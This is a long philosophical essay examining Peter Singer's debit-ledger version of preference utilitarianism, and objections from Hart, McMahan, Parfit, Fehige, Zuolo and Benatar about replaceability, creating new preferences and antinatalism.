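A rule between these two would let a debit lapse when a person gives up a desire of her own accord, but not when someone else takes it away. Most people would probably want this rule, but Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. She considers a similar rule, that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. She thinks the reasons for it would have to come from the value of autonomy, which has no natural place in a theory concerned only with the amount of satisfied preference.

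Singer can partly answer this problem because he counts the preferences we would have if we were fully informed and thinking calmly. The six-year-old might not have wanted to be an astronaut under those conditions, and Ana might still want to live if the manipulation were clumsy. But a thorough enough manipulation would also change what she would want on calm reflection. This gap doesn't affect his account of killings without such manipulation, which include almost all actual killings, because there he needs only the claim that death itself doesn't cancel the debit.

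### Miserable children and happy ones

Singer thinks the model is supported by how well it handles choices about whom to create. In Parfit's case of the two women, suppose a child with the defect would have an entry of −30 and a child without it an entry of −10. Each woman has then made the ledger worse by 20, which would explain why they have done equally wrong. Continuing with Business As Usual is likewise wrong because it leaves larger debits than Sustainability would.

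These results assume that a worse life leaves more preferences unsatisfied, which need not be true. A child with a serious disability might want less and get nearly all of it, while a healthy child with grand ambitions might fall far short of them. On the ledger, the first child would then have the smaller negative balance. Singer says only that the child with the defect is likely to have the larger negative balance.

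The debit model fits the common opinion that it is wrong to conceive a miserable child but not obligatory to conceive a happy one. Suppose a miserable child would have preferences with a total weight of 50 and satisfy 5 of that weight. The child's entry is −45, whereas having no child leaves the ledger at zero, so it is wrong to conceive the child. Now suppose a happy child would have preferences with a total weight of 1,000 and satisfy all of them. This child's entry is zero, the same as having no child, so a couple may do either. On the credit view, the miserable child's life comes to −40 and the happy child's to +1,000, which would give the couple a strong reason to have the happy child.

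The happy child reaches zero only if every preference is satisfied, which is true of no real child. Singer sees that this seems to make having any child wrong. Apart from this problem, the model explains both halves of the common opinion with a single rule, without judging possible misery and possible happiness by different standards. But the rule itself is asymmetric, since satisfaction can cancel a debit but never exceed it. The explanation will not convince someone who doubts that rule, so its strength depends on the argument about the package.

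R. M. Hare, who taught Singer at Oxford, reached a different result through a similar thought experiment. Hare enjoyed his life and was glad that his parents had not aborted the fetus he developed from. He concluded that, other things being equal, we should not abort a fetus that would become a person who enjoys life, at least if no other child would be born in its place. Singer points out that this argument would also justify breeding happy animals for painless slaughter.

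Singer replies that Hare has overlooked a difference between imagining ourselves in the place of someone who exists and in the place of someone who may never exist. The existing person has preferences that our action can satisfy or thwart, but the possible person will have preferences only if we decide to create that person. Giving water to someone who is thirsty satisfies a desire she already has, but we have no reason to make people thirsty so that we can give them water. In Singer's view, we likewise have no obligation to create people just because they would be able to satisfy most of their preferences.

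## Can a successor with better-satisfied preferences make up for a killing?

The National Humanities Center, a research institute in North Carolina, hosted an online discussion of Singer's chapter. Its *Comments on* (2011) contains the philosophers' responses and Singer's answers, which he posted together on 4 March. Mark Bernstein and Leslie Francis both asked whether a successor could do well enough to justify a killing. Singer's answers to them, a few paragraphs apart, are hard to reconcile.

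### Bernstein's near-clone

Bernstein agreed that his own death would be bad in a way that the death of a merely conscious being is not. He wants to write books, see his family and go on living, and an animal with equally pleasant experiences could not make up for that loss. But he then considered a successor who is virtually his clone, who can come into existence only after his death, and who will have more of his own preferences satisfied than Bernstein would have had. He asked whether a preference utilitarian who accepts the total view has any principled, impartial reason not to choose the clone.

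Singer answered that, on the debit model, satisfying the clone's preferences would only cancel the debits opened by creating the clone, so it could not compensate for thwarting Bernstein's. He added that he did not understand why it mattered that the successor was a clone.

Bernstein said only that this detail was there to block Singer's reply to Hart. Perhaps he meant that a near-clone would want the same things as the original, so the original's preferences would seem to be satisfied. This is partly right, because some preferences can be satisfied after a person's death. If Ana wants someone to finish the history of her village, a successor with her talents can satisfy that preference after she dies, but not a preference to finish it herself or to watch her son grow up. McMahan reports that Bernard Williams calls desires that death does not necessarily frustrate "non-I" desires.

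Killing Ana leaves 80 units of her preferences unsatisfied, against 10 if she lives. Suppose that 20 of the 80 are non-I desires and that a near-clone satisfies them all. Killing her then leaves a debit of 60, which is still much worse than sparing her. A near-clone can therefore do more for Ana than most strangers could, but only by doing things she already wanted done, and the clone's own satisfactions still add nothing.

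### What could outweigh a debit?

Francis distinguished between cancelling a debit and outweighing it. She argued that even if a successor's satisfied preferences do not cancel the debit a killing leaves, a utilitarian should accept that larger credits can outweigh it. Denying this would require giving debits "a kind of absolute moral weight", which she found implausible. If credits can outweigh debits, Hart's question is still open.

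Singer agreed with her that they can. He said he was claiming only that creating another being with a life as good as the victim's would have been does not by itself balance the debit. He thought this was enough to defeat the replaceability argument as it applies to animals raised for food, but conceded that it does not rule out killing one being to make way for another with "a much better life".

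On a strict reading of the ledger, a much better life makes no difference, because no entry can rise above zero. Ben's entry is zero whether the preferences he satisfies have a total weight of 200 or 2,000. If a much better life can justify a killing, it must be because of something other than the successor's own satisfied preferences. Singer describes his ledger as one "of debits and credits", but he does not say what would count as a credit.

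One possible source is the preferences of people who exist anyway. Ben might become a surgeon who saves many of them, or be the child a couple has wanted for years. Satisfying their preferences would reduce their debits, and a large enough reduction would outweigh what Ana loses. But then Ben's usefulness to others would justify the killing, not the quality of his life. A useful but miserable Ben might improve the total more than a happy, idle one. This is a coherent way to outweigh a debit, but it doesn't fit what Singer said to Francis.

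The other possible source is value that does not depend on preferences. A much better life would presumably contain more pleasure, and perhaps more love, friendship and knowledge, and Singer told Bernstein that he was now more open to the idea that some things are good independently of anyone's present preferences. This source fits his concession better and suggests a way to reconcile his two replies. Bernstein had asked about a successor with more satisfied preferences, and Singer told him what follows if we accept the debit view. When Singer answered Francis, he may have had his whole theory in mind, including the goods that do not depend on preferences.

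On this reading the replies are consistent, but the one to Bernstein is incomplete. People who get more of what they want usually also enjoy their lives more. If the clone would be much happier than Bernstein, the concession to Francis applies to the clone too, and the ledger alone can't rule out replacing Bernstein.

The concession also suggests that Singer did not hold a view McMahan thinks he needs, namely that no amount of preference-independent value can outweigh a person's desire to go on living. Anyone who held that view would have no reason to make an exception for a much better life. Singer no longer defends the combination. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) writes that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" it causes him. His excuse for its awkwardness is that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time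 the third edition was due at the publisher.

The second edition had a related problem. Singer wrote there that the value of creating and satisfying a desire depends on whether "the experience as a whole" will be desirable. In *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, Persson writes that this sounds like classical utilitarianism, which is concerned with pleasure, and finds it hard to reconcile with the ledger. In the 2011 text, the value depends on whether the experience fits preferences we already have. That makes sense for the diner who takes a walk first, but it can't justify a credit for creating Ben, who has no preferences until someone creates him.

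### Perfectly satisfied successors

Suppose only preferences matter. In the original example, the total was −10 if Ana lived and −90 if Ben replaced her. If Ben satisfies every preference he ever has, he adds nothing to the total, so replacing Ana gives −80, which is still 70 worse than sparing her.

Improving Ben's life or adding more successors cannot change this result, because even a perfectly satisfied person adds zero to the ledger. No total of new satisfactions can justify the killing under the strict ledger, though a large enough total could under a rule that gives extra weight to thwarted preferences. If the ledger is right, Singer has an answer to Hart's question as Hart put it.

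The result is stronger than some of Singer's own wording. He writes that the birth of another being is "insufficient compensation" for a person's death, which suggests that the birth is worth something. Under a strict debit model, it is worth nothing in itself, and it usually makes things slightly worse because every real person has some unsatisfied preferences. A killer who had a child to make amends would only add to the debits, unless the child satisfied preferences that someone already had.

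The ledger also provides the impartial reason that Bernstein asked for. The formula adds up unsatisfied preferences, whoever has them, and there are more of them if Ana dies. It does not treat her preferences as special because they are hers or because she was there first. In the National Humanities Center discussion, David Sztybel had doubted that any impartial reason existed. He could not see why the uniqueness of preferences should matter to a utilitarian if it doesn't matter whose happiness is lost. However, the ledger's reason protects Ana only as long as her death would leave more preferences unsatisfied than her life would.

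### The preferences Ana has not formed yet

In the original example, we assumed for simplicity that Ana would form no new preferences. Singer doesn't discuss how later preferences affect the entry of someone who already exists, but we can work it out from the formula.

Suppose that Ana will form new preferences over the years if she lives, and that those left unsatisfied will have a total weight of 90. Together with the 10 from her present preferences, they bring the total to −100 if she lives. If someone kills her now, the later preferences never form and the total is −80 as before, which is better by 20. If the killer also creates the original Ben, the total is −90, which is still better than −100. On the debit model, then, the killing is justified with or without a successor. Ben does not compensate for the killing, since creating him makes the outcome worse than killing Ana and creating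 nobody.

A life that leaves 90 units unsatisfied need not be a bad one. Ana satisfies nine-tenths of her present preferences. If she does equally well in future, new preferences with a total weight of 900 will leave 90 units unsatisfied and 810 satisfied. On the debit model, none of those 810 units counts in favour of her living, and killing her becomes the better option once her later preferences leave more than 70 units unsatisfied. At her usual rate of success, that takes new preferences with a weight of just over 700, about seven times what she has now. This reasoning applies especially to young people because they have so many preferences still to form.

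The credit view does not have this problem. It scores Ana's life at +800 and her death at −60. Even if her new preferences had a weight of only 90 and she satisfied none of them, the credit view would still favour sparing her, since sparing her would score −10 and killing her would score −60.

In his essay on preferences and death, McMahan criticizes the view that a death is bad only because it thwarts desires the victim already has. Some people agree to have a child only because a partner wants one, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything they had built their lives around before. A teenager may care little about the things that will matter to him in middle age, yet losing them may be most of what makes his death bad. The strict ledger is worse than the view McMahan criticizes in one respect, because it counts the teenager's later frustrations as a reason to kill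 him but gives his later satisfactions no weight as a reason to spare him.

Uniacke's objection is similar, but it concerns preferences that already exist, such as the composer's ambition to write a great opera. The debit model can avoid that objection because debits remain after death, so the unwritten opera leaves the same debit whether the composer dies in January or lives to see her ambition fail. But if someone kills her, the preferences she would have formed later never create a debit.

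Singer could try to leave Ana's later preferences out of the sum. He can't exclude them just because they lie in the future, since he counts the preferences that a miserable child would form and those of people in the twenty-third century. He might instead exclude only the later preferences of people who already exist, if those preferences depend on what we decide. That would remove the argument for killing Ana, and it might make little difference otherwise in practice. Preventing someone from developing a craving she could never satisfy would not be good in itself, but most people already want to avoid such cravings, and Singer would count that preference. He would find it harder to explain why an unsatisfied preference should count if it belongs to a new person but not if it belongs to Ana.

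Another reply is that killing is rarely the only way to prevent frustration. If a friend could help Ana satisfy all her later preferences, the total would be −10, and killing her would again be far worse. A maximizing theory recommends killing only if no better option is available. This makes the problem less common but doesn't remove it, because some frustration is unavoidable in any long life. The friend could also bring the total to −10 by preventing Ana from forming any new preferences, but few people would consider that kind.

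Giving Ana's desire to go on living more weight than the figures suggest helps only up to a point. If we add 100 to its weight, killing her leaves −180 instead of −80. The killing is then better once her later preferences leave more than 170 unsatisfied. Her unsatisfied later preferences can outweigh any finite weight we give the desire if she has enough future ahead of her.

### When Ben already exists

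Ana's life may also conflict with the preferences of someone who is already alive. Suppose Ben's preferences have a total weight of 200, of which 120 will go unsatisfied if Ana lives and only 5 if she dies, perhaps because he needs her heart. If Ana lives, the total is −130 (her 10 and his 120). If a surgeon kills her and gives Ben the heart, the total is −85 (her 80 and his 5), which is better by 45.

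These figures are invented, but they fit the two-person conflict that Zuolo thinks Singer cannot rule out in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* Ben is self-conscious too, so his plans count in the same way as Ana's, and in this example he has more of them at stake. Zuolo adds that his critique considers only the strength of preferences and does not depend on imagining a society of utilitarians or on claiming that utilitarianism defeats itself.

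Killing Ana for her heart is not replacement, just as killing you is not replacement in Frey's example of the millions who want you dead. The same people exist whichever option the surgeon chooses, so the credit view ranks the options in the same order as the debit model, with +130 for killing Ana and +40 for sparing her. Singer would face this objection even if he gave up the debit model.

Bernstein thought that satisfying a preference is good only if the preference is worthy of being satisfied. If Ben simply hated Ana and wanted her dead, a theorist who agreed with Bernstein could oppose the killing by leaving Ben's preference out of the sum. Singer replied that he would need to hear more about what makes a desire unworthy. Even with a good explanation, the proposal wouldn't help if Ben needed a heart, because wanting to live isn't unworthy.

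Singer could also argue, much as he does about sadists, that a society does better if its surgeons never kill one patient to save another, even when the calculation favours it in a particular case. That is a good reason for a firm rule against such killings, but it is less clear that the rule would bind a surgeon who was certain that nobody would find out. Zuolo concludes that Singer's theory can't prohibit killing people in secret, and he argues that the same is true of the hedonistic utilitarianism that Singer later adopted. The problem there is esoteric morality, the idea that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. According to Zuolo, Singer has not shown that such exceptions would be rare.

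Surprisingly, the same figures favor creating an organ clone with a normal mind in order to kill her for her heart. Singer thinks that no successor could make up for killing such a clone, but the patient who needs the heart is not a successor. Suppose that the clone has Ana's figures and the patient has Ben's. If nobody creates the clone, the patient's unsatisfied preferences bring the total to −120. If someone creates the clone and lets her keep her heart, the total is −130. If a surgeon takes her heart for the patient, the total is −85, the best of the three results on the ledger. That total includes the clone's wish to keep her heart, but the patient's preferences outweigh it.

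### Creating the successor first

In an ordinary case of replacement, Ben will exist only if Ana dies. A killer could instead create Ben first, in circumstances where he needs something that only Ana's death can provide. Nothing in Singer's chapter deals with this case, which combines Hart's question with Zuolo's. The ledger has three outcomes to compare:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
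| Ana lives and nobody creates Ben | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Someone creates Ben, and Ana lives | −10 | −120 | −130 |
| Someone creates Ben and then kills Ana | −80 | −5 | −85 |

Creating Ben is wrong because it lowers the total from −10 to −85 at best. Once he exists, −10 is no longer available. Killing Ana then gives −85 and sparing her gives −130, so the theory requires killing her. Ben therefore replaces Ana through a wrong act followed by a required one, although the total is far worse than if Ana had been left alone and Ben had never been created.

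The method works only if Ben's preferences conflict with Ana's survival. If his life would go equally well whether or not Ana lived, killing her would only add 70 to the debits. But someone who can create people may also be able to create the conflict, by giving Ben a weak heart or a consuming desire for something that only Ana's death can provide. Eight new people with weaker preferences would also be enough if Ana's death spared each of them 10 units of frustration, since the total of 80 would outweigh the 70 she loses.

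Hart asked why new preferences could not outweigh existing ones. Under Singer's debit model, satisfying new preferences never makes up for thwarting Ana's, but relieving the frustration of new preferences can, provided the people who have them already exist.

This is consistent because an act can be wrong while a better alternative is available and right once someone has removed that alternative. Anyone considering both steps in advance can see that the plan ends at −85, so the ledger gives them a decisive reason not to begin. But the person who has to make the second choice may have had no part in the first. If she finds both Ana and Ben alive, it does not help Ana that creating Ben was wrong.

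Singer's best reply would again appeal to general rules. If people knew that others would kill to satisfy preferences created for that purpose, they would have an incentive to create such preferences. A society might therefore do best to ignore these preferences, as it ignores sadistic desires. Ignoring them could deter a deliberate killer, but it would be hard on Ben, who did not choose his weak heart and wants to live as much as anyone does. The reply also wouldn't apply if Ben's parents had him for ordinary reasons and learned only later that he needed a heart. Nobody would then have tried to exploit the theory, and the choice would still be between −130 and −85.

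## Is satisfying a newly created preference never a gain?

Singer's answer to Hart assumes that creating a new preference and then satisfying it has zero value. His main illustration, thirst, is a poor test of this assumption because thirst is unpleasant. Parfit's story of the addict is a better test.

### The addict's mornings

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which you wake each morning with a strong desire for an injection of a drug. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful in themselves. The desire would become very painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour, but you always have the drug to hand. Otherwise you spend your days as you do now.

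The case is an objection to what Parfit calls Summative theories of what is good for a person. These theories give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, according to its intensity, and add them up. This is the credit view applied to a single life. You would prefer not to be an addict, so the drug leaves one desire unfulfilled, but that desire may be far weaker than the craving. Suppose it has a weight of 20 and each morning's craving a weight of 50. You are then 30 units ahead on the first morning and more than 18,000 ahead after a year.

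Parfit finds it implausible that the drug benefits you, and most readers will probably agree. On the debit model, each satisfied craving adds zero and your wish not to be an addict subtracts 20, so the drug makes you slightly worse off.

A supporter of the credit view might try ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that great pain could then not be bad for anyone. Someone in great pain strongly wants not to be in that state, but she would also prefer not to have this desire, since the state would not be painful if she didn't dislike it.

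His own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would globally prefer not to be addicted. The cravings don't count separately, because you already considered them in forming that preference.

On this theory, unlike on the ledger, a new preference can make a life better. Parfit compares two options by looking at the preferences a person would have under each. Suppose someone could either go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. If he would be mildly glad to have gone out but very glad to have stayed in, reading gives him the better evening. The same method applies to a man who has a child only to please his partner and finds that he loves being a father. He would have been mildly glad to be childless, but as a father he is very glad to have the child. Fatherhood has given him the better life, although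 the preference that makes it better did not exist beforehand. On the ledger, both lives score zero if he satisfies all his preferences either way.

The addict case is therefore good evidence that satisfying some new desires adds nothing, but Parfit's own theory explains the case without implying that this is true of all new desires.

### Fehige's principle

Fehige wrote in a 1998 paper that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," a line quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*. In his view, what matters is that preferences not be frustrated. His principle holds only if other things are equal, because satisfying the extra preference might also satisfy or frustrate others.

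This principle agrees with the ledger formula about final outcomes, but Fehige and Singer arrive at zero in different ways. Fehige compares having a satisfied preference with having no preference. Singer describes a process in which a new preference opens a debit and satisfaction later cancels it. This suggests that wanting something is a bad state to be in until one gets it, which is often untrue. Fehige's comparison doesn't depend on that suggestion, so an objection to Singer's debit model may not refute Fehige's principle.

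Fehige also recognizes fewer kinds of value than Singer does. He assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. In the preface to their collection, Fehige and Wessels endorse the view that morality is essentially about welfare, and welfare about preferences. Singer also counts pleasure and perhaps other goods that don't depend on preferences. If a life goes well in a way that the ledger can't record, Singer can look for the missing value among those goods, but Fehige can't.

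### Reasons to go on living

McMahan accepts the debit model for what Williams calls conditional desires, such as thirst, though he notes that a drink can be intensely pleasant to someone who is dehydrated enough. He objects to Singer extending the model to categorical desires, which give us reasons to stay alive. In McMahan's view, satisfying a conditional desire only helps us avoid being badly off, but forming and satisfying a categorical desire must make us positively better off if satisfying preferences is any part of well-being.

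The addict's craving also looks conditional, since few people would stay alive for the sake of tomorrow's injection. McMahan can therefore agree with Parfit about the drug. If McMahan is right, the two examples that best support the debit model both involve conditional desires, and he already accepts the model for those.

However, the ledger can also explain why categorical desires give us reasons to live. A historian halfway through a book has a reason to stay alive because her death would leave the book unfinished and the debit open. The ledger does not imply that it was good for her to start wanting to write the book, unless the project also served other desires she had.

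It is also unclear whether satisfying a new categorical desire is always a gain. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, though he could do important work in applied mathematics. If he lives for this, his desire is categorical, and there will always be more grass to count. Suppose someone offered to give you the same desire, which would serve nothing you want now. The offer doesn't seem much more attractive than the drug, so satisfying a new desire isn't a gain just because the desire is categorical.

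New desires can also make a person give up the life she already has. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would increase a happy person's lifetime well-being but make her abandon her most important goals, her career and the people she loves. It suggests that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would prefer to honour her present attachments. McMahan can agree, because he thinks new categorical desires improve a person's life only if she remains highly psychologically continuous with her earlier self. But he adds that this condition is unnecessary when we create someone new, who has no earlier self to lose. It therefore doesn't prevent Ben's satisfied desires from counting as a gain.

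### Can a life be better than neutral?

McMahan's most basic objection is that, on the debit model, no one's life could be worth living without some other source of value. McMahan observes that we begin with no desires and that the first ones we acquire are conditional. Categorical desires come later, as our minds mature. If forming a desire puts us in a state of privation and satisfying it only ends that state, then someone who achieves everything she sets out to do ends up where she started, and anyone with a lasting frustrated desire ends up worse off.

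He concludes that forming a desire and satisfying it must be a positive good for a person. If that is true of people who already exist, he argues, it should also be true when we create someone who will form and satisfy desires of her own. The prior existence view, which counts only people who exist independently of our choice, might block this last step, but Singer rejects that view because of cases like the miserable child's.

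The objection doesn't show that the debit model is inconsistent. Fehige could reply that satisfying preferences can at best bring a life to zero, and that people still have reasons to live if dying would leave more of their preferences unsatisfied. His principle also doesn't require him to call every unsatisfied desire a privation. But he would still have to give up the ordinary belief that some lives go well, rather than merely not badly, at least if only preferences matter.

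Parfit also imagines choosing between fifty years of extremely high quality, full of love and achievement, and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. The long life contains nothing bad and a few small pleasures each day. On a Summative theory, enough of these days add up to a better life than the fifty years, but Parfit doesn't believe the long life would be better.

The ledger avoids this result because satisfied desires add nothing, however long the dull life lasts. But they add nothing to the fifty excellent years either. If the excellent life includes one failed ambition and the dull one includes no frustrated desires, the ledger ranks the dull life higher. Parfit thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he lived. The dull life would then contain a large frustrated preference, and the ledger could rank it lower. But if the person living the dull life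 never wanted anything more, the ledger still ranks that life higher. It is therefore hard to accept the ledger as a complete account of how well a life goes.

### Running out of things to want

We also use up our desires by satisfying them. People finish their studies, raise their children and complete the projects they once lived for. McMahan argues that for our lives to keep going well, we have to form new categorical desires and satisfy those too. On Singer's debit model, forming new desires seems pointless, or even unwise, since any of them might be frustrated.

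Suppose that Marta, at sixty, has satisfied all her preferences, so her ledger stands at zero. She could take up astronomy, which would give her new preferences with a total weight of 40, of which she would satisfy 35. On the debit model, her ledger would go from 0 to −5, so she would do better not to start. On the credit view, astronomy would be a gain of 30.

Singer could reply that Marta probably has a standing desire for a good life, and that astronomy would help satisfy it. Suppose she wants to be absorbed in something, this desire has a weight of 20, and nothing absorbs her. Her entry is then −20. If astronomy satisfies three-quarters of this desire, 5 units of it remain unsatisfied, along with 5 units of her new desires, so her entry rises to −10. Astronomy is now worth starting, even though her preferences about it add no value of their own.

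McMahan answers that such a reply leaves the preference theory without content. He asks what continuing to have a good life could consist in, on the debit view, apart from satisfying the desires one already has. If someone instead has a standing desire to form and satisfy new desires, he asks what reason she could have for it, since satisfying them would do her no good and they might be frustrated. He thinks the defender has adopted another view of what is good for people without acknowledging it.

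That works against a vague desire for "a good life", because the defender must say what such a life contains. It works less well against Marta's desire for absorption, which has a definite object and doesn't presuppose that satisfying new preferences is good. A preference theorist may also hold that our most basic desires need no further justification. But appealing to a standing desire only covers people who have the right one. If Marta felt no lack before someone lent her a telescope, the ledger implies that her new interest gave her nothing, however much it came to mean to her.

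The standing desire must also be for something fairly specific. If Marta only wanted new desires that she could satisfy, Parfit's drug would suit her just as well as a telescope would.

McMahan adds that we often benefit from striving for what we want as well as from getting it. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930) that lacking some of what we want is "an indispensable part of happiness." Russell thought that people who can gratify every whim without effort lose this part of happiness. McMahan takes this as a direct challenge to the idea that an unsatisfied desire is merely a privation.

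This is a fair criticism of the debt metaphor, but it weakens the formula less. If only the final balance counts, as Singer seems to need, the years a climber spends wanting to reach a summit don't count against her so long as she gets there. That still leaves the question of why the effort makes her life better. Russell answers that it makes her happy, and someone who counts happiness as a separate good can accept that.

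### Is the desire worth satisfying?

The grass counter and the addict both get what they want, but what they want doesn't seem worth having. Bernstein's requirement that a preference be worthy of satisfaction would explain why neither gains anything. In the National Humanities Center discussion, he held that satisfying an unworthy preference is good neither for the person who has it nor for the world. He did not argue for this, and he admitted that it gives up the attraction of explaining what is good without already appealing to value.

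Singer replied that preference utilitarianism doesn't offer such an explanation anyway. It is itself the claim that only satisfied preferences are good, and he allowed that this might be mistaken. His request for an account of unworthy desires is reasonable, since whoever decides which desires are worthy will decide much of what the theory recommends.

Bernstein's suggestion would still remove some of the evidence for the ledger. If the addict gains nothing because the injection isn't worth wanting, we can explain this without supposing that satisfying a new preference never adds anything. But he doesn't establish the credit view either. He was confident that a preference must be worthy for its satisfaction to be good, but questioned whether worthiness is enough.

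Parfit ends his appendix with a view that could fill this gap, though he doesn't commit to it. Some hedonists argue that knowledge or the awareness of beauty would not be good if it brought no enjoyment and nobody wanted it to continue. They conclude that all the value lies in the enjoyment or the desire. Parfit replies that they assume the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps what is good for someone is to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty, while strongly wanting just these things. Either half might have little or no value without the other.

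Arguing from the addict to the ledger could make the same mistake. In that example, the object of the desire has nothing worthwhile about it, and satisfying the desire is worth nothing. On the combined view, it doesn't follow that satisfaction is worth nothing in every case. The addict gains nothing, but the reluctant father gains a great deal, because he and his child love each other and he wants this. His desire is part of the good even though it is new. The combined view seems to fit the examples better than either the ledger or the plain credit view, but it requires a list of things worth wanting, which a pure preference theory doesn't have.

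### Crediting the pleasure instead

A defender of the debit model may not need to go that far. She can agree that astronomy improves Marta's life and say that the improvement comes from the pleasure Marta takes in it. People seldom enjoy what they have no interest in, so new desires are usually valuable as a means to enjoyment. This explains why we welcome hunger before a good dinner, why Russell's striver is happier than someone who gets everything without effort, and why the addict gains nothing from injections that give no pleasure.

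One difficulty is that people want more than pleasure. Parfit mentions Freud, who near the end of his life refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Once Freud has this preference, the debit model can count it in his favour. But if only pleasure could count as a credit, those months of thinking could add nothing good to his life, however much he valued them. Singer could also count knowledge, love and meaningful work as credits. These are much the same things that the combined view treats as worth wanting, but Singer would count them as good whether or not anyone wants them.

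Crediting new pleasures also raises a problem about what pleasure is. Parfit denies that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share any distinctive quality. In his view, they are alike in that we want these experiences while we are having them, and the more we want them, the greater the pleasure. If he is right, to credit a new pleasure is to credit a satisfied new preference about one's present experience. The ledger would then have an exception for one large class of preferences, and its defender would have to explain why. She could avoid this by holding that pleasure is good whether or not anyone wants it, as Singer already says of the pig's pleasure, but she would then have to reject Parfit's account.

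If that reply succeeds, a defender of the debit model can grant that new desires usually add value and still hold that satisfying them is no gain in itself. But then she also has to count the pleasure of people who don't yet exist. Ben's satisfied preferences still couldn't make up for killing Ana, but his enjoyment might, unless Ana's preferences take priority over it. McMahan argues that a priority strong enough to protect Ana would also make it wrong to have children.

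## Can the ledger avoid implying that no one should be born?

The ledger counts against having children even before preferences are given priority over pleasure. Since nobody satisfies every preference, even a very happy child who will get nearly everything she wants leaves a small negative entry, while a child who is never conceived leaves none. Singer calls this a serious objection to his account and says it implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

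The objection concerns births that affect nobody else, but most births do affect other people. Suppose a woman's wish for a child has a weight of 30, and 10 units of the child's preferences would go unsatisfied. Having the child then improves the total by 20. Singer allows for such cases, writing that on the debit view we should presumably create people only if existing people would otherwise have larger negative balances, because they want children or want later generations to exist.

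This defence works less well for a whole family line, because the daughter will probably want a child too. Imagine a line in which each woman wants one daughter, a preference with a weight of 30, and has other preferences with a total weight of 10 that go unsatisfied. If the first woman has no child, the total is −40. If she has a daughter who then has none, the total is −50 (10 for the mother and 40 for the daughter), and each further generation lowers it by another 10. Some generation will be the last, and unless its members mind being childless less than the first woman would have, continuing the line only postpones the frustration and adds more debits.

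### Schopenhauer and Benatar

Singer doesn't dismiss this conclusion as absurd, but compares it to the pessimism of the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and to some strands of Buddhist thought. According to Schopenhauer, we are always striving for something, and once we get it, new desires take its place, so satisfaction brings only brief relief from a negative state. Schopenhauer concludes that life isn't worth having and that the most we can hope for is release from being born again.

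The South African philosopher David Benatar defends a similar pessimism in *Better Never to Have Been*. He is an antinatalist, which means he thinks it is wrong, other things being equal, to bring anyone into existence. In Singer's summary, one of Benatar's arguments starts from something like the debit view, that having an unfulfilled desire is bad because it means being dissatisfied. Benatar then argues that we spend most of our lives with unfulfilled desires, and that the occasional satisfactions most of us achieve do not outweigh these long negative states.

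Benatar's argument differs from the ledger in two ways. He counts the time we spend wanting things against life, whereas Singer seems to need to count only the final balance, so a desire that takes forty years to satisfy leaves no debit. In this respect, life comes out better on the ledger than in Benatar's argument. But Benatar, as Singer reports him, finds that satisfactions are too few to outweigh the bad states, which suggests that more of them might be enough, whereas on the ledger no number of satisfactions could make up for a single unsatisfied wish.

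Most people think that their lives go better than Benatar says. In a 2010 *New York Times* essay on Benatar's book (quoted in Patheos' *Party our way to extinction* (2010) and Christianity Today), Singer gives Benatar's explanation that we suffer from "pollyannaism", an illusion that may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer suggests that supporters of the ledger could similarly say that we resist their conclusion because we have evolved an instinct to reproduce and care for our offspring. Such explanations may make us less confident that life is good, but they don't show that it isn't. Natural selection presumably also gave us our aversion to pain, and few people conclude from this that pain isn't bad.

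### Party & Go

Singer adds a third policy, Party & Go, to the two in his climate case. Under it, we use energy even more recklessly than under Business As Usual and all have ourselves sterilized, so that nobody will be around to suffer the consequences. He assumes, while admitting it is implausible, that everyone agrees to the plan, nobody minds belonging to the last generation, and other animals are no worse off, perhaps because we sterilize them too.

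On these assumptions, people who already exist do better under Party & Go than under either of the other policies, and no one else ever exists to have an unsatisfied preference. The ledger therefore ranks Party & Go, which leaves no descendants at all, above both Sustainability and Business As Usual. Singer had praised the debit model for explaining why Sustainability is better than Business As Usual, and it still does.

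Singer accepts that if the debit view requires Party & Go, many people will count this as an objection to the view, and so to his argument that persons are not replaceable. He then imagines two universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains sentient life. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-aware beings who have love, friendship, meaningful work and children. They add to their knowledge and write music as good as Mozart's. They prevent or relieve many forms of suffering, but they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires.

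In *The Empty Universe* (2011), the philosopher Jean Kazez works out how each view of preferences ranks the universes. If every satisfied preference is a positive good, the Peopled Universe is best because it contains the most satisfaction. On the debit view, the Nonsentient Universe is best because every other universe contains uncancelled debits. Singer says that a preference utilitarian could "bite the bullet" and hold that the Nonsentient Universe is as good as the Peopled one, but a supporter of the strict ledger has to hold that it is better.

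The ledger also gives odd results when we compare two inhabited universes. Singer describes a Hellish Universe that contains only small children, who suffer agonizing pain for several years and then die. Suppose it has one billion children, each with an entry of −45, like the miserable child in the earlier example, for a total of −45 billion. If the Peopled Universe has five billion inhabitants who each leave 10 units unsatisfied, its total is −50 billion. The ledger therefore ranks the Hellish Universe higher, although each of its inhabitants fares far worse than anyone in the Peopled Universe. This ranking seems harder to accept than the claim that an ordinary birth is slightly bad.

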